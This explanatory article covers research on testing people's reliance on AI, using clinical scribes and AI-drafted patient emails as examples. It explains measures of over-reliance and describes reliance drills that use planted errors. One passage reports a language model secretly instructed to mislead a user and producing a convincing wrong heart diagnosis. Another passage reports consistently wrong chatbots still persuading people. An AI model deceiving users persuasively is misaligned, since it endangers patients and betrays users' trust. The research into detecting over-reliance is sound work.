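# Red-Teaming Human-AI Systems to Find User Vulnerabilities in Trust and Reliance

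## What does it mean to red-team people's reliance on AI?

Red-teaming means attacking a plan or system on purpose to find its weaknesses before an enemy exploits them or they cause an accident. In AI, the term usually means writing prompts that lead a model to produce something harmful. When testers red-team people's reliance on AI, they examine a person, an AI system and a setting together, and look for the conditions in which someone accepts a wrong answer, hands over a decision they should have kept, or ignores good advice.

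A hypothetical case from medicine shows why all three parts matter. Ambient digital scribes are programs that record a consultation and draft the clinical note, which the clinician then checks and approves. On a day shift, a hospital doctor who uses one reads each draft through and restores a penicillin allergy that the software left out. A week later, at the end of a night shift with nine drafts waiting, the same doctor approves them all unread, and one of them is also missing an allergy.

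The doctor is invented, but researchers have described the conditions. In *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) argue that clinician review is a fragile safeguard. Drafts that are usually "good enough" encourage clinicians to read faster and faster, and a doctor who checks hours later has to remember what the patient said. Employers who adopt the software to save time can make careful checking look like waste. Their paper is a commentary, not an experiment, but *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 article, similarly reports that people using automated aids are least likely to catch errors when the system has mostly been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when their shift is ending. Even so, according to *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in healthcare, human review brought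 clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes down from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice what is missing.

User vulnerability is a raised chance of harm from inappropriate reliance, and it arises from a person, a situation and a system together, so it would be a mistake to call this doctor gullible or the scribe a dangerous product. If the scribe made mistakes in every third note, even a tired doctor would probably keep reading the notes. *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019), a study of highly automated driving, likewise treats trust and reliance as products of an interaction between user, system and situation. Testers also can't assume they know what tiredness will do. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a 2025 study of undersea threat detection, notes that it is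 hard to characterise how an operator and an automated aid interact even in a comfortable laboratory, and that sleep loss complicates this further.

### Trust, reliance and how they come apart

Trust is an attitude, the willingness to depend on a system when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output or handing it a decision, whether or not the person trusts it. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, is the standard source for this distinction. It describes a sequence in which beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the system, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it. Our tired doctor may distrust the scribe but approve its notes anyway because the handover meeting starts in ten minutes. A questionnaire about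 trust therefore cannot replace a record of what people did.

Over-reliance means accepting output that is wrong, or delegating a task that the person would have done better. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring output that is right and would have helped. Appropriate reliance means telling right advice from wrong and acting accordingly. Lee and See give an example of each failure from before chatbots. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

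Public records of AI incidents include cases of over-reliance. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) used three language models to label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, and counted a case as over-reliance only when all three agreed. The number of cases grew as AI spread between 2015 and 2025, and they made up a sustained share of all incidents. The database includes only failures that someone noticed and reported. Cases where people ignored good advice are rarely reported, so such a count would be a poor measure of under-reliance.

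Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over one's own checking or over contrary evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, uses a formal definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. It separates omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system failed to flag it, from commission errors, in which they follow a wrong instruction from the system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes harms from automation bias that range from false legal accusations to deaths.

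Under these definitions, if eight of the nine unread drafts were correct, the doctor over-relied only once, despite doing the same thing all nine times. For their incident count, Ibrahim and colleagues used a looser test, reliance without adequate verification, which would cover all nine. The stricter definition is easier to score, but it misses careless approval unless the system errs, so testers often have to induce errors.

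### Misuse, disuse and the right amount of trust

Much of the field's vocabulary goes back to 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley described how people deal with automation using four terms, including *use*, *misuse* and *disuse*. *Use* means that operators voluntarily turn automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. *Disuse* is the neglect of automation, which they attributed largely to false alarms. When faults are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. For example, a detector might catch 99% of real faults and raise a false alarm in 1% of normal cases. If a fault occurs once in a thousand cases, the detector will sound about 110 times in 10,000 cases, but only about ten of those alarms will be real, which gives operators a reason to ignore it.

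*Abuse*, their last term, applies to designers and managers who automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. A hospital that buys a scribe and then shortens every appointment commits abuse in this sense, and makes the doctor more likely to misuse the scribe. A search for vulnerable users would miss the hospital's role if it examined only the users.

In AI policy, "misuse" now tends to mean deliberate harm, such as asking a chatbot for help with a cyberattack. The 1997 sense of the word describes the tired doctor who doesn't read the scribe's draft. It is clearer to call the first malicious use and the second over-reliance.

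To prevent both misuse and disuse, Lee and See proposed that people's trust should match what the system can do. They call this overall match calibration. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. Resolution is how precisely trust varies with capability. If a scribe records 99% of medicines correctly in a quiet consultation and 80% when relatives join in, a doctor who trusts it almost equally in both has poor resolution. Specificity concerns whether trust is tied to particular functions or times. A doctor might trust the scribe with the patient's history but not with doses, or trust it less after a bad software update.

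Well-calibrated trust does not guarantee good decisions about single cases. A doctor who knows that 5% of a scribe's drafts contain an error, and rejects 5% of them at random, has judged the scribe correctly but will catch only about one error in twenty. Calibrating trust also requires someone to know what the system can do. That is harder with language models, because their answers may be partly right or matters of opinion, and because their versatility, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, can give an illusion of competence at everything. Lee has since returned to the subject for more capable machines in *Trusting Automation* (Chiou and Lee, 2023).

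### From war games to tests of reliance

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game adopted by the Prussian army in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red for the enemy. In the RAND Corporation's Cold War simulations for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency formed red teams to probe classified systems. After the attacks of September 2001, security teams increasingly tested buildings and staff as well as computers, using phishing emails and impersonation. The term came into use in AI late. Less than a year after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise.

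Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues observe in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* that military and security red teams expected failure to come from human, technical and contextual factors acting together. The usual exercise with generative AI is narrower. Organisers gather a group, give it access to a model, invite it to elicit bad behaviour by prompting, and analyse the results. Testing people's reliance on AI brings the human and contextual factors back into red-teaming.

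Red-teaming reliance also needs a different definition of failure. Testers who attack a model often pose as a hostile user and count it as a success when the model produces something harmful. In a test of reliance, the user typically wants a correct clinical note or a sound answer, and the failure occurs when they act on a wrong output or reject a right one. The wrong output may look harmless, as with a note that omits a patient's allergy, which would pass any filter for dangerous text.

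Usability testers ask whether people can get their work done with a product and where they struggle. An AI scribe, which drafts clinical notes for a doctor to approve, might do very well on such a test because approval takes one click, but that also makes it easy to approve a note without reading it. Security tests of staff are closer to red-teaming reliance because they also try to trick people at work. But a doctor can't pass a reliance test by rejecting every AI draft, the way an employee can pass a phishing test by refusing every phishing email, because the AI system is legitimate and mostly right. Organisations that run reliance drills, in which they plant errors in the AI output that staff use, therefore have to check whether staff reject correct output as well as whether they accept errors.

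The aim is to find the worst combinations of person, situation and system. Suppose doctors catch 95% of serious errors by day and 40% at the end of a night shift, when one in ten of the errors occurs. Overall, they catch 89.5%. A purchasing committee might be satisfied with that figure and not realize that doctors miss most serious errors at the end of a night shift.

Searching many combinations of users and conditions for the worst result can produce false positives. Five groups of users, four settings and three versions of a system make 60 combinations. If no real differences existed and testers applied the customary 5% threshold to each, about three combinations would still show a statistically significant difference by chance. Testers therefore need to check the worst result with new participants, and they can't use it to estimate how common the failure is.

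The instructions given to red-teamers also affect what they find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then ran 22,500 automated attacks on five models, keeping the attacker and attack method fixed. Instructions that named a harm very broadly or very exactly led to more successful attacks than those in between. Worked examples were associated with more successful attacks, and explicit definitions of harm with fewer. The attackers were language models, so these effects may not carry over to tests on people. The paper's broader point, that whoever writes the instructions limits what an exercise can find, very likely does. For example, a team that sets out to study wrong doses may never learn about missing allergies.

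### The case against testing the model alone

Current practice leaves most of this out. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who design and evaluate red-teaming datasets. Only three reported methods for multi-turn conversations. Practitioners often did not address "risk for whom", and they tended to assume a generic population rather than consider teenagers or older adults separately. The sample is too small to represent the whole industry, but the omissions match what other critics have found.

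Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Static AI Evaluations* that testing a model alone can exaggerate some risks and miss others. A model's falsehoods may do no harm if users consistently notice and reject them, while some harms develop only through feedback between a person and a model over a series of exchanges. A model's score also does not reliably predict how well people will do with it. The paper cites earlier work that compared several models on five tasks and found that the model that performed better alone was not always the better partner. A later Oxford trial of medical advice also suggested this. The paper proposes human interaction evaluations, in which human subjects either use the model or respond to it.

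Majumdar and colleagues broaden the scope of red-teaming further, to cover a system from conception to retirement. They want red teams to ask at the design stage how users might come to over-rely on the product.

Tests of the model alone are still useful because they are cheap and a laboratory can repeat them on every new version. For some outputs, such as instructions for making a poison, the danger also depends little on whether an ordinary user is tired or trusting. Ibrahim and Huang's team acknowledges that tests with people cost more, are harder to replicate, and may use participants who don't resemble the real users. The argument is a good reason to add tests of interaction wherever harm depends on somebody's judgement, but not to stop attacking models.

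It is less clear whether "red-teaming" is a good name for the result. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises and found no agreement on purpose, participants or disclosure. The organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only half of the cases. The paper concluded that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". Extending the term to users makes it even vaguer. Singh and colleagues add that "adversarial" sometimes refers to malicious attackers and sometimes to any severe test, and a test of reliance is mostly adversarial in the looser sense.

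The objection is decisive against a law or contract that demands "red-teaming" without giving further detail, but it is much weaker against a requirement that specifies the system version, the users, the setting, which failure to count, and what result requires someone to act. Feffer and Sinha's team drew up a bank of questions for much the same purpose.

### From a suspicion to a remedy

A full test of the night-shift problem would begin by choosing users and settings, such as junior doctors at the end of a night with a queue of drafts. For this preparation, testers could follow the design from Ibrahim and Huang's team, identifying the risk, describing the context of use, and then settling the details of the evaluation. They would then provoke a failure, perhaps by deleting an allergy from a simulated patient's draft note. They would measure which doctors restore the allergy and which delete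 correct material from sound drafts. If the night-shift result looks bad, they would try to confirm it with other doctors and errors, and compare it with results from a daytime group.

The hospital then has to act, for example by moving the checking to a protected half-hour, having the software compare allergies with the patient's existing record, or no longer using the scribe at night. Majumdar and colleagues would have the hospital track each finding and check that the fix has not introduced a new problem.

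## How are over-reliance and under-reliance measured?

When a doctor accepts a correct AI diagnosis, an observer can't tell whether the doctor relied on the AI or had already reached the same conclusion. If the diagnosis is wrong, the doctor may have abandoned a better one or never had one. Researchers therefore need to know what the person would have decided alone. They usually find out by having the person answer a question before seeing the AI's advice, then give a final answer afterward.

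This two-step design comes from psychological research on how people take advice from each other. Of the 22 experiments on reliance on AI advice reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 used a design with two or more steps. In a typical experiment, from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each of 16 reviews, participants gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw the AI's verdict, and could then change both. They earned 12 cents for each correct decision and did not learn how they were doing. The AI classified about 86% of such reviews correctly, but the researchers chose the 16 so that half of its verdicts were wrong.

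Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice may change how they behave. It can make them think harder, which reduces over-reliance, or it can attach them to their first answer, which Schemmer and colleagues suspect made their participants slow to accept good advice. Many real systems also never collect an independent answer. A doctor who uses an AI scribe, for example, starts from the draft note. Testers can instead compare doctors who have the draft with doctors who write the note themselves. If 90% of doctors record an allergy unaided and only 50% restore it to a draft that omits it, the draft has probably caused omissions, but testers can't tell which doctors would have remembered the allergy without the draft.

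### Eight possible cases

The user's first answer, the AI's advice and the user's final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight cases. Raees and Papangelis describe three views on how to label these cases.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
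| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
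| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

Ten of the 22 studies used the traditional view, which ignores the answer a person gave before seeing the AI's. Someone who was already wrong before the AI gave the same wrong answer therefore counts as over-relying, even though the AI didn't change their answer.

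Another ten studies used the appropriateness view, which comes from Schemmer and colleagues. This view leaves out the four cases in which the person's first answer and the AI's advice agree. If the final answer is also the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. If the final answer is different, it is hard to call that reliance on either.

The dominance view, used in only two studies, concerns how much technology sways people's decisions, for better or worse. Its labels can mislead because "over-reliance" includes any switch from one's own answer to the AI's. A person who corrects a mistake by switching to the AI's answer shows "beneficial over-reliance", which is appropriate reliance under the usual definition.

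The table works best for questions with two options. If there are five possible diagnoses, a doctor and an AI can give different wrong ones. A doctor who switches from their own wrong diagnosis to the AI's has relied on the AI, but is in the same row of the table as a doctor who never changed their diagnosis.

### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

Several common measures describe how much people follow an AI without regard to whether it is right. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, give formulas for two of them:

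- Agreement fraction = final decisions that match the AI's advice ÷ all decisions
- Switch fraction = decisions in which the person switched to the AI's answer ÷ decisions in which they first disagreed with it

The agreement fraction can be high simply because the person and the AI often give the same answers. To avoid this, the switch fraction is calculated only from cases where they initially disagreed.

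For numerical estimates, researchers use weight of advice, which is the distance the person moved divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice:

- Weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Suppose a doctor expects a patient to stay in hospital for four days, the AI predicts ten, and the doctor settles on seven. The doctor has moved three days toward an AI estimate that was six days away, so the weight of advice is 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5. The weight is undefined if the AI's estimate is the same as the doctor's first estimate. It would be 0.5 whether the patient went home after four days or after ten, so a high weight of advice is not evidence of over-reliance.

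### RAIR and RSR

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates to measure whether people follow AI advice only when it is right. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people switch to the AI's correct advice after a wrong first answer. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often people keep a correct first answer when the AI's advice is wrong.

- RAIR = cases with a wrong first answer, right advice and a right final answer ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice
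- RSR = cases with a right first answer, wrong advice and a right final answer ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Both run from 0 to 1. A low RAIR indicates under-reliance, and a low RSR indicates over-reliance.

In a hypothetical test of 100 yes-or-no questions, the person's first answer and the AI's advice are both right on 50, only the AI is right on 30, only the person is right on 10, and neither is right on 10. Alone, the person would score 60 and the AI 80. User A always follows the AI. User B switches to the AI's answer on 24 of the 30 questions where only the AI is right, and keeps their own answer on 8 of the 10 where only the person is right. Neither user changes an answer that the AI agrees with.

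| Measure | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Agreement fraction | 100% | 86% |
| Switch fraction | 100% | 65% |
| RAIR | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| RSR | 0 | 0.8 |

The two users differ by only two points in accuracy, although A catches none of the AI's errors and B catches eight of the ten that they could have caught. This gap in catching errors would matter if the AI got worse. Suppose, after a bad software update, only the AI is right in 10 cases and only the person is right in 30. User A's accuracy falls to 60%, while B still scores 82% if B's RAIR and RSR stay the same.

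Readers also need to check the denominator of a reported "over-reliance rate". User B twice switched from a right first answer to the AI's wrong one. Raees and Papangelis list a formula that divides such cases by all initial disagreements, which gives 2 in 40, or 5%. Dividing by the cases where B was initially right and the AI was wrong gives 2 in 10, or 20%. Under the traditional view, the ten shared errors also count, so B over-relied in 12 of the 20 cases with wrong advice, or 60%. Rates from studies that use different formulas can't be compared unless the studies publish the counts.

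RSR is often uncertain because it depends on a small number of cases. If someone keeps a correct answer despite wrong advice in eight of ten cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. In the hotel-review experiment, the AI misjudged roughly eight of the reviews each participant saw, and participants alone were right slightly more than half the time, so one person's RSR would typically be based on about four or five reviews. That many cases per person is enough to compare groups but not to label an individual gullible. Testers can get more cases by planting errors in the AI's advice.

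In that experiment, participants who saw only the AI's verdict had an RAIR of 30%, meaning they rejected most of the advice that would have corrected them. Their RSR was 72%. Other participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI. Their RAIR was higher, at 39%, while their RSR, at 69%, did not differ significantly.

Schemmer and colleagues also set a standard for good enough reliance, which is that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. The pair beats the AI alone if the person corrects more of the AI's errors than they add by rejecting its right answers. User B corrects eight errors and adds six, so beats the AI by two points. User A corrects none and adds none, so only equals it. A person who always ignores an AI less accurate than they are would also pass this check, so testers must also compare the pair with the person alone. Neither group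 in the hotel-review experiment met the standard.

Some researchers combine success with right and wrong advice into one score, which can hide a trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR (people accepted good advice more often) compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered RSR (people resisted bad advice less often) compared with no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised a combined appropriate-reliance score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanations made people more willing to follow the AI, but there was no sign that they helped people tell right advice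 from wrong.

### When always following the AI is sensible

A user with good judgement can still have a low RSR. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and a doctor 60%, and nothing in the case or the advice shows when the AI is wrong. The doctor does best by following the AI every time, as User A does, and will then accept all of its errors. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that judging each decision by whether the advice turned out to be right mixes up following the AI too often or too rarely with following it in the wrong cases.

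They define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker, who knows how likely the AI and the person are to be right in each case, given the information available, and chooses between their answers accordingly. The calculation uses four scores:

- The baseline is the score from always following whichever of the two is better on average. In the example this is the AI, with 80.
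- The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score. If the information shows perfectly which of the two is right, this is 90, because only the ten cases where both are wrong are lost.
- The mis-reliant benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI as often as the real user does, but picks the best cases in which to do so.
- The last score is what the user actually achieved.

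The reliance loss is the benchmark score minus the mis-reliant benchmark score. The discrimination loss is the mis-reliant benchmark score minus the user's actual score. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, which is the most that combining the person and the AI could add. In this example, the gap is ten points.

The ideal decision-maker follows the AI in 30 of the 40 disagreements, or 75%. User A follows it in all 40. The highest possible score for doing so is 80, so A's whole ten-point shortfall is reliance loss. User B follows the AI in 26 disagreements, or 65%. An ideal decision-maker who also followed it 26 times would do so only when the AI was right, and would score 86. B therefore loses four points by following the AI too rarely, and another four, from 86 to 82, by following it in the wrong cases. Dividing by ten makes each of B's losses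 0.4.

By this definition User B under-relies overall, even though each of B's two decisions to accept wrong advice is over-reliance in the usual sense. Anyone who uses the framework needs to say whether "over-reliance" refers to a single decision or to an overall rate.

The split also doesn't show directly how to help someone. Telling User A to follow the AI less could lower A's accuracy. If A rejected the AI's advice in ten of the 40 disagreements at random, A would on average lose 7.5 right answers and gain 2.5. Accuracy would fall from 80% to 75%, even though A would now follow the AI at the ideal rate. A needs some way to recognise the AI's errors. Guo and colleagues accept that an intervention meant to reduce one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

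Applying the framework to three published experiments changed the interpretation of their results. In a study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. The researchers suspected that the AI's explanations had not improved results because they led people to over-rely on it. People did follow the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In an earlier hotel-review study by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by consulting them, so the experiment had little chance of showing that people and AI together do better than the AI alone.

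The hardest part is estimating the benchmark. When every case is unique, as with written reviews, researchers can't observe how often the AI is right in identical cases. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treated each outcome as if the ideal decision-maker could have known it. This overestimates what anyone could achieve, so it probably exaggerates the discrimination loss. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate that grouped similar cases. The framework also assumes that the final decision is either the person's answer or the AI's, so it doesn't cover a doctor who combines the two.

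Its advantage over RAIR and RSR, which give every error equal weight, is that it can take account of stakes. If the scoring rule penalises a missed penicillin allergy a hundred times more than a misspelt name, testers could see that a doctor who catches nine errors in ten is still dangerous if the one they miss is always an allergy.

### Why trust questionnaires predict reliance poorly

Stated trust in an AI was only weakly related to reliance when Schemmer and colleagues measured both, although asking about trust takes much less work than building cases with known answers. Participants rated four statements, such as "I think I can trust the AI", from 1 to 7. Greater trust went with a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, as one would expect, but the standardised coefficients were only 0.06 and −0.05, so a difference of one standard deviation in trust went with about a twentieth of a standard deviation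 in either rate. Highlighting the influential words raised RAIR without changing trust, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the effect.

Other studies have found a stronger link. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's scores on a scale of trust and intention to rely correlated at 0.425 with how much they followed AI advice. This moderate correlation explains about 18% of the variation in behaviour. The scale would be useful for predicting which of two large groups will follow an AI more, but poor for predicting what an individual will do.

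Two doctors may both rate their trust in an AI at 5 out of 7, but one may catch its errors because they know the subject better. Even a perfect measure of trust would not show whether someone relies on an AI too much or too little, because trust makes people more likely to accept both good and bad advice. People can also rely on an AI they distrust, like the tired doctor with the scribe. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, students expressed low trust in AI because of its invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily. The researchers attribute this reliance to AI's social advantages over a human expert.

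### Long conversations

All of these measures need a decision that the AI can influence and a right answer to score it against. Some chatbot conversations provide both. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) kept the two-step design but replaced the single piece of advice with a chat of up to five minutes. Participants answered 30 two-option reasoning questions, discussed five of them with a chatbot and then answered those five again. The study also recorded changes in confidence, which captured the chatbot's influence on people who kept their answer but went, for example, from 90% sure to 55% sure. When participants did not find out whether their answers were right, a chatbot with a record of consistently wrong advice persuaded them at least as often as one with a record of right advice (48% and 38% of the time, respectively).

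Ibrahim and colleagues argue that measures such as the switch fraction assume a single point of decision, advice that a person accepts or rejects whole, and a known right answer. These assumptions can fail when someone spends three weeks asking a chatbot whether to leave their job. The person may have no clear opinion at the start, and the chatbot may influence which options they consider long before it recommends one. They may accept its budget but reject what it says about their manager, and nobody can say for certain what the right decision was. Ibrahim and colleagues propose several alternatives to such measures.

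For written work, testers could measure how much of the AI's text survives. Edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one text into another, and similarity scores can compare meaning sentence by sentence. However, edit distance doesn't measure how important the changes are. Suppose an AI scribe omits a penicillin allergy from a 200-word note. One doctor adds the three words "allergic to penicillin" and approves the rest. Another rewrites 60 words to improve the style and misses the allergy. The doctor who caught the omission appears to rely on the AI far more when measured by edit distance. Testers would have to mark the important passages in advance and score those separately.

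For conversations, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking how much users adopt from the chatbot from turn to turn, and whether early suggestions anchor later decisions. In the career example, testers might find that an option the chatbot raised on the first day became the user's plan by the third week. But the user might have thought of it anyway, and chatbots tend to echo what users already believe, so the user may have influenced the chatbot instead. To establish cause, testers could randomly vary the early suggestion and compare what users decide, or ask for a provisional decision at several points, though asking may itself make people more careful, as in the two-step design.

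Another proposed measure is whether people check the AI's answers, for example by opening sources or asking follow-up questions. This would identify a doctor who approves notes without reading them, whom a count of accepted errors would miss if the notes were correct. But conversation records show only some of this checking. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies. Among replies to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% questioned or disputed it. The rest were counted as "accepting", which means only that the user continued without a visible check. The data did not include clicks on sources or searches elsewhere, so a user who looked up a drug dose on another site would appear to have accepted the chatbot's answer. Asking the chatbot "Are you sure?" counts as checking, even though the reassurance comes from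 the same system. More checking is also not always better, since a person who verifies every trivial answer gains little from using an AI.

Where there is no right answer, Ibrahim and colleagues would look at later outcomes, such as whether users achieved their goals and how they were faring days or weeks afterwards. They suggest calling it over-reliance when someone relied on the model and did not get the desired outcome, and under-reliance when someone didn't rely on it, failed, and would have succeeded only by relying on it. These definitions depend on the outcome instead of the usual test of whether the output was wrong, so they confuse bad advice with bad luck. If 100 patients follow a model's sound advice to have an operation that succeeds 90% of the time, about ten will count as having over-relied. The test for under-reliance requires knowing what would have happened if the person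 had followed the advice they ignored, which testers can never observe for one individual. They could estimate it for a group by randomly giving some people access to the AI and following up everyone, including those who stopped using it.

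## What do deliberately planted errors reveal?

A good AI scribe makes few mistakes, and if a doctor overlooks one, the hospital may not find out until the patient is harmed. Testers who plant errors don't have to wait for real ones. They decide when an error appears, know the correct version, and can stop a bad note before it enters a patient's record.

### How a reliance drill works

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that organisations discreetly and regularly test their own staff with planted errors, in exercises called reliance drills. Staff who recognise and reject the error pass, and an investigator flags the rest as possibly over-reliant.

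The paper defines over-reliance as trying to follow AI advice on a problem you would have solved better alone. An attempt is enough, so a drill can count a doctor who presses "send" on a bad email even if the system blocks it. The organisation has to decide what "better" means, for example whether a quick answer with a small error is better than a slow answer with none.

Investigators can write the errors themselves or have the language model produce them. In one example from the paper, a hidden instruction told GPT-4o Mini, an OpenAI model, to mislead the user as convincingly as possible. The model then attributed a patient's unusual heart sound to a narrowed aortic valve, when the correct cause was a hole between the heart's upper chambers. Generating errors this way is easy, but a model instructed to persuade makes a different kind of mistake from a scribe that leaves out a line. Someone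 also has to read each error before a doctor sees it, to judge how dangerous it is.

Hunter and colleagues set out five steps, which they apply to a hypothetical system that drafts doctors' emails to patients:

1. Investigators choose the error. It can't be too obvious, but it has to be serious enough that missing it matters. In the emails, they would insert a small piece of wrong medical information that could affect a patient's health.
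2. They assess the risk. The email system could block all sending during a drill, and a doctor with an urgent message could suspend drills for a while.
3. They run the drill, perhaps in one email out of every thousand, and flag any doctor who tries to send the altered draft.
4. They look for harm, which includes damage to morale and a swing toward rejecting good drafts. Some staff may also try to avoid drills by switching to AI tools that the employer doesn't monitor.
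5. They correct over-reliance, starting with a simple warning. Doctors who keep failing might take a course on habits such as using checklists. If many fail, the organisation might add safeguards or, in an extreme case, stop using the AI.

The paper proposes a trial of drills but does not report running any. At least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 hard multiple-choice questions in an hour. One group would have no AI, another AI advice, and a third the same advice plus one or two drills, with feedback after each. If drills work, the third group should over-rely on the AI less than the second without scoring worse overall. A lower score could mean that the students had begun to reject good advice. The trial would show whether a drill makes people more careful for the rest of the hour, but not whether the effect lasts into the next month.

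A 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues closely resembled the email example. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. Medical Economics reported that all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error. The patients were fictitious and the doctors knew they were in a study, so they could do better or worse at work.

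### What a missed error means

The share of people who miss a planted error depends heavily on which error the tester chose. This effect can be large in simulated phishing, in which an employer sends its staff fake scam emails. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight months of these simulations at UC San Diego Health, an American healthcare organisation with 19,789 active staff. They found that 1.8% of recipients clicked the link in a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked one about vacation policy. A hospital could likewise make its doctors look careful or careless by changing the error. Hunter and colleagues suggest using a range of errors from subtle to obvious when no clear threshold exists. Testers would also need to give each department the same set of errors to compare them fairly.

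People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of it in trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers. In the Biro simulation, 22% of the drafts contained errors. A doctor who has just found one mistake may look harder for the next, so a test with so many errors may underestimate how often doctors miss rare ones.

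Testers also have to decide what to tell people. Staff at UC San Diego Health knew that the organisation sent fake phishing emails but not when. A doctor who expects a drill this morning will probably read more carefully than usual, so a fully announced drill measures what doctors can catch, and an unannounced one what they normally catch. Running both can be useful. If doctors catch 90% of planted errors when warned and 50% when not, most of their misses without a warning come from inattention, and more medical teaching won't help much.

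Live drills are more realistic than training exercises but also more dangerous. Hunter and colleagues would base the choice on how confident investigators are that they can stop a drill before it does harm. That confidence should be lower where people work under time pressure or make irreversible decisions. For nuclear command and control, Hunter and colleagues rule out live drills and allow only exercises in a separate training environment.

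The hardest part is knowing what the person would have done without the AI. Suppose 40 out of 100 doctors send a draft with the wrong dose of an antibiotic. If 35 out of 100 similar doctors would also get the dose wrong when writing the email themselves, the draft added only about five failures. Most of the doctors who missed the error did not know the dose, and they need a dosing table more than training on when to trust AI. By the paper's definition, they did not over-rely, because they would have done no better alone, but the drill's pass-or-fail rule would flag all 40. The Biro results also lack this comparison, because every doctor in that study had a draft to work from.

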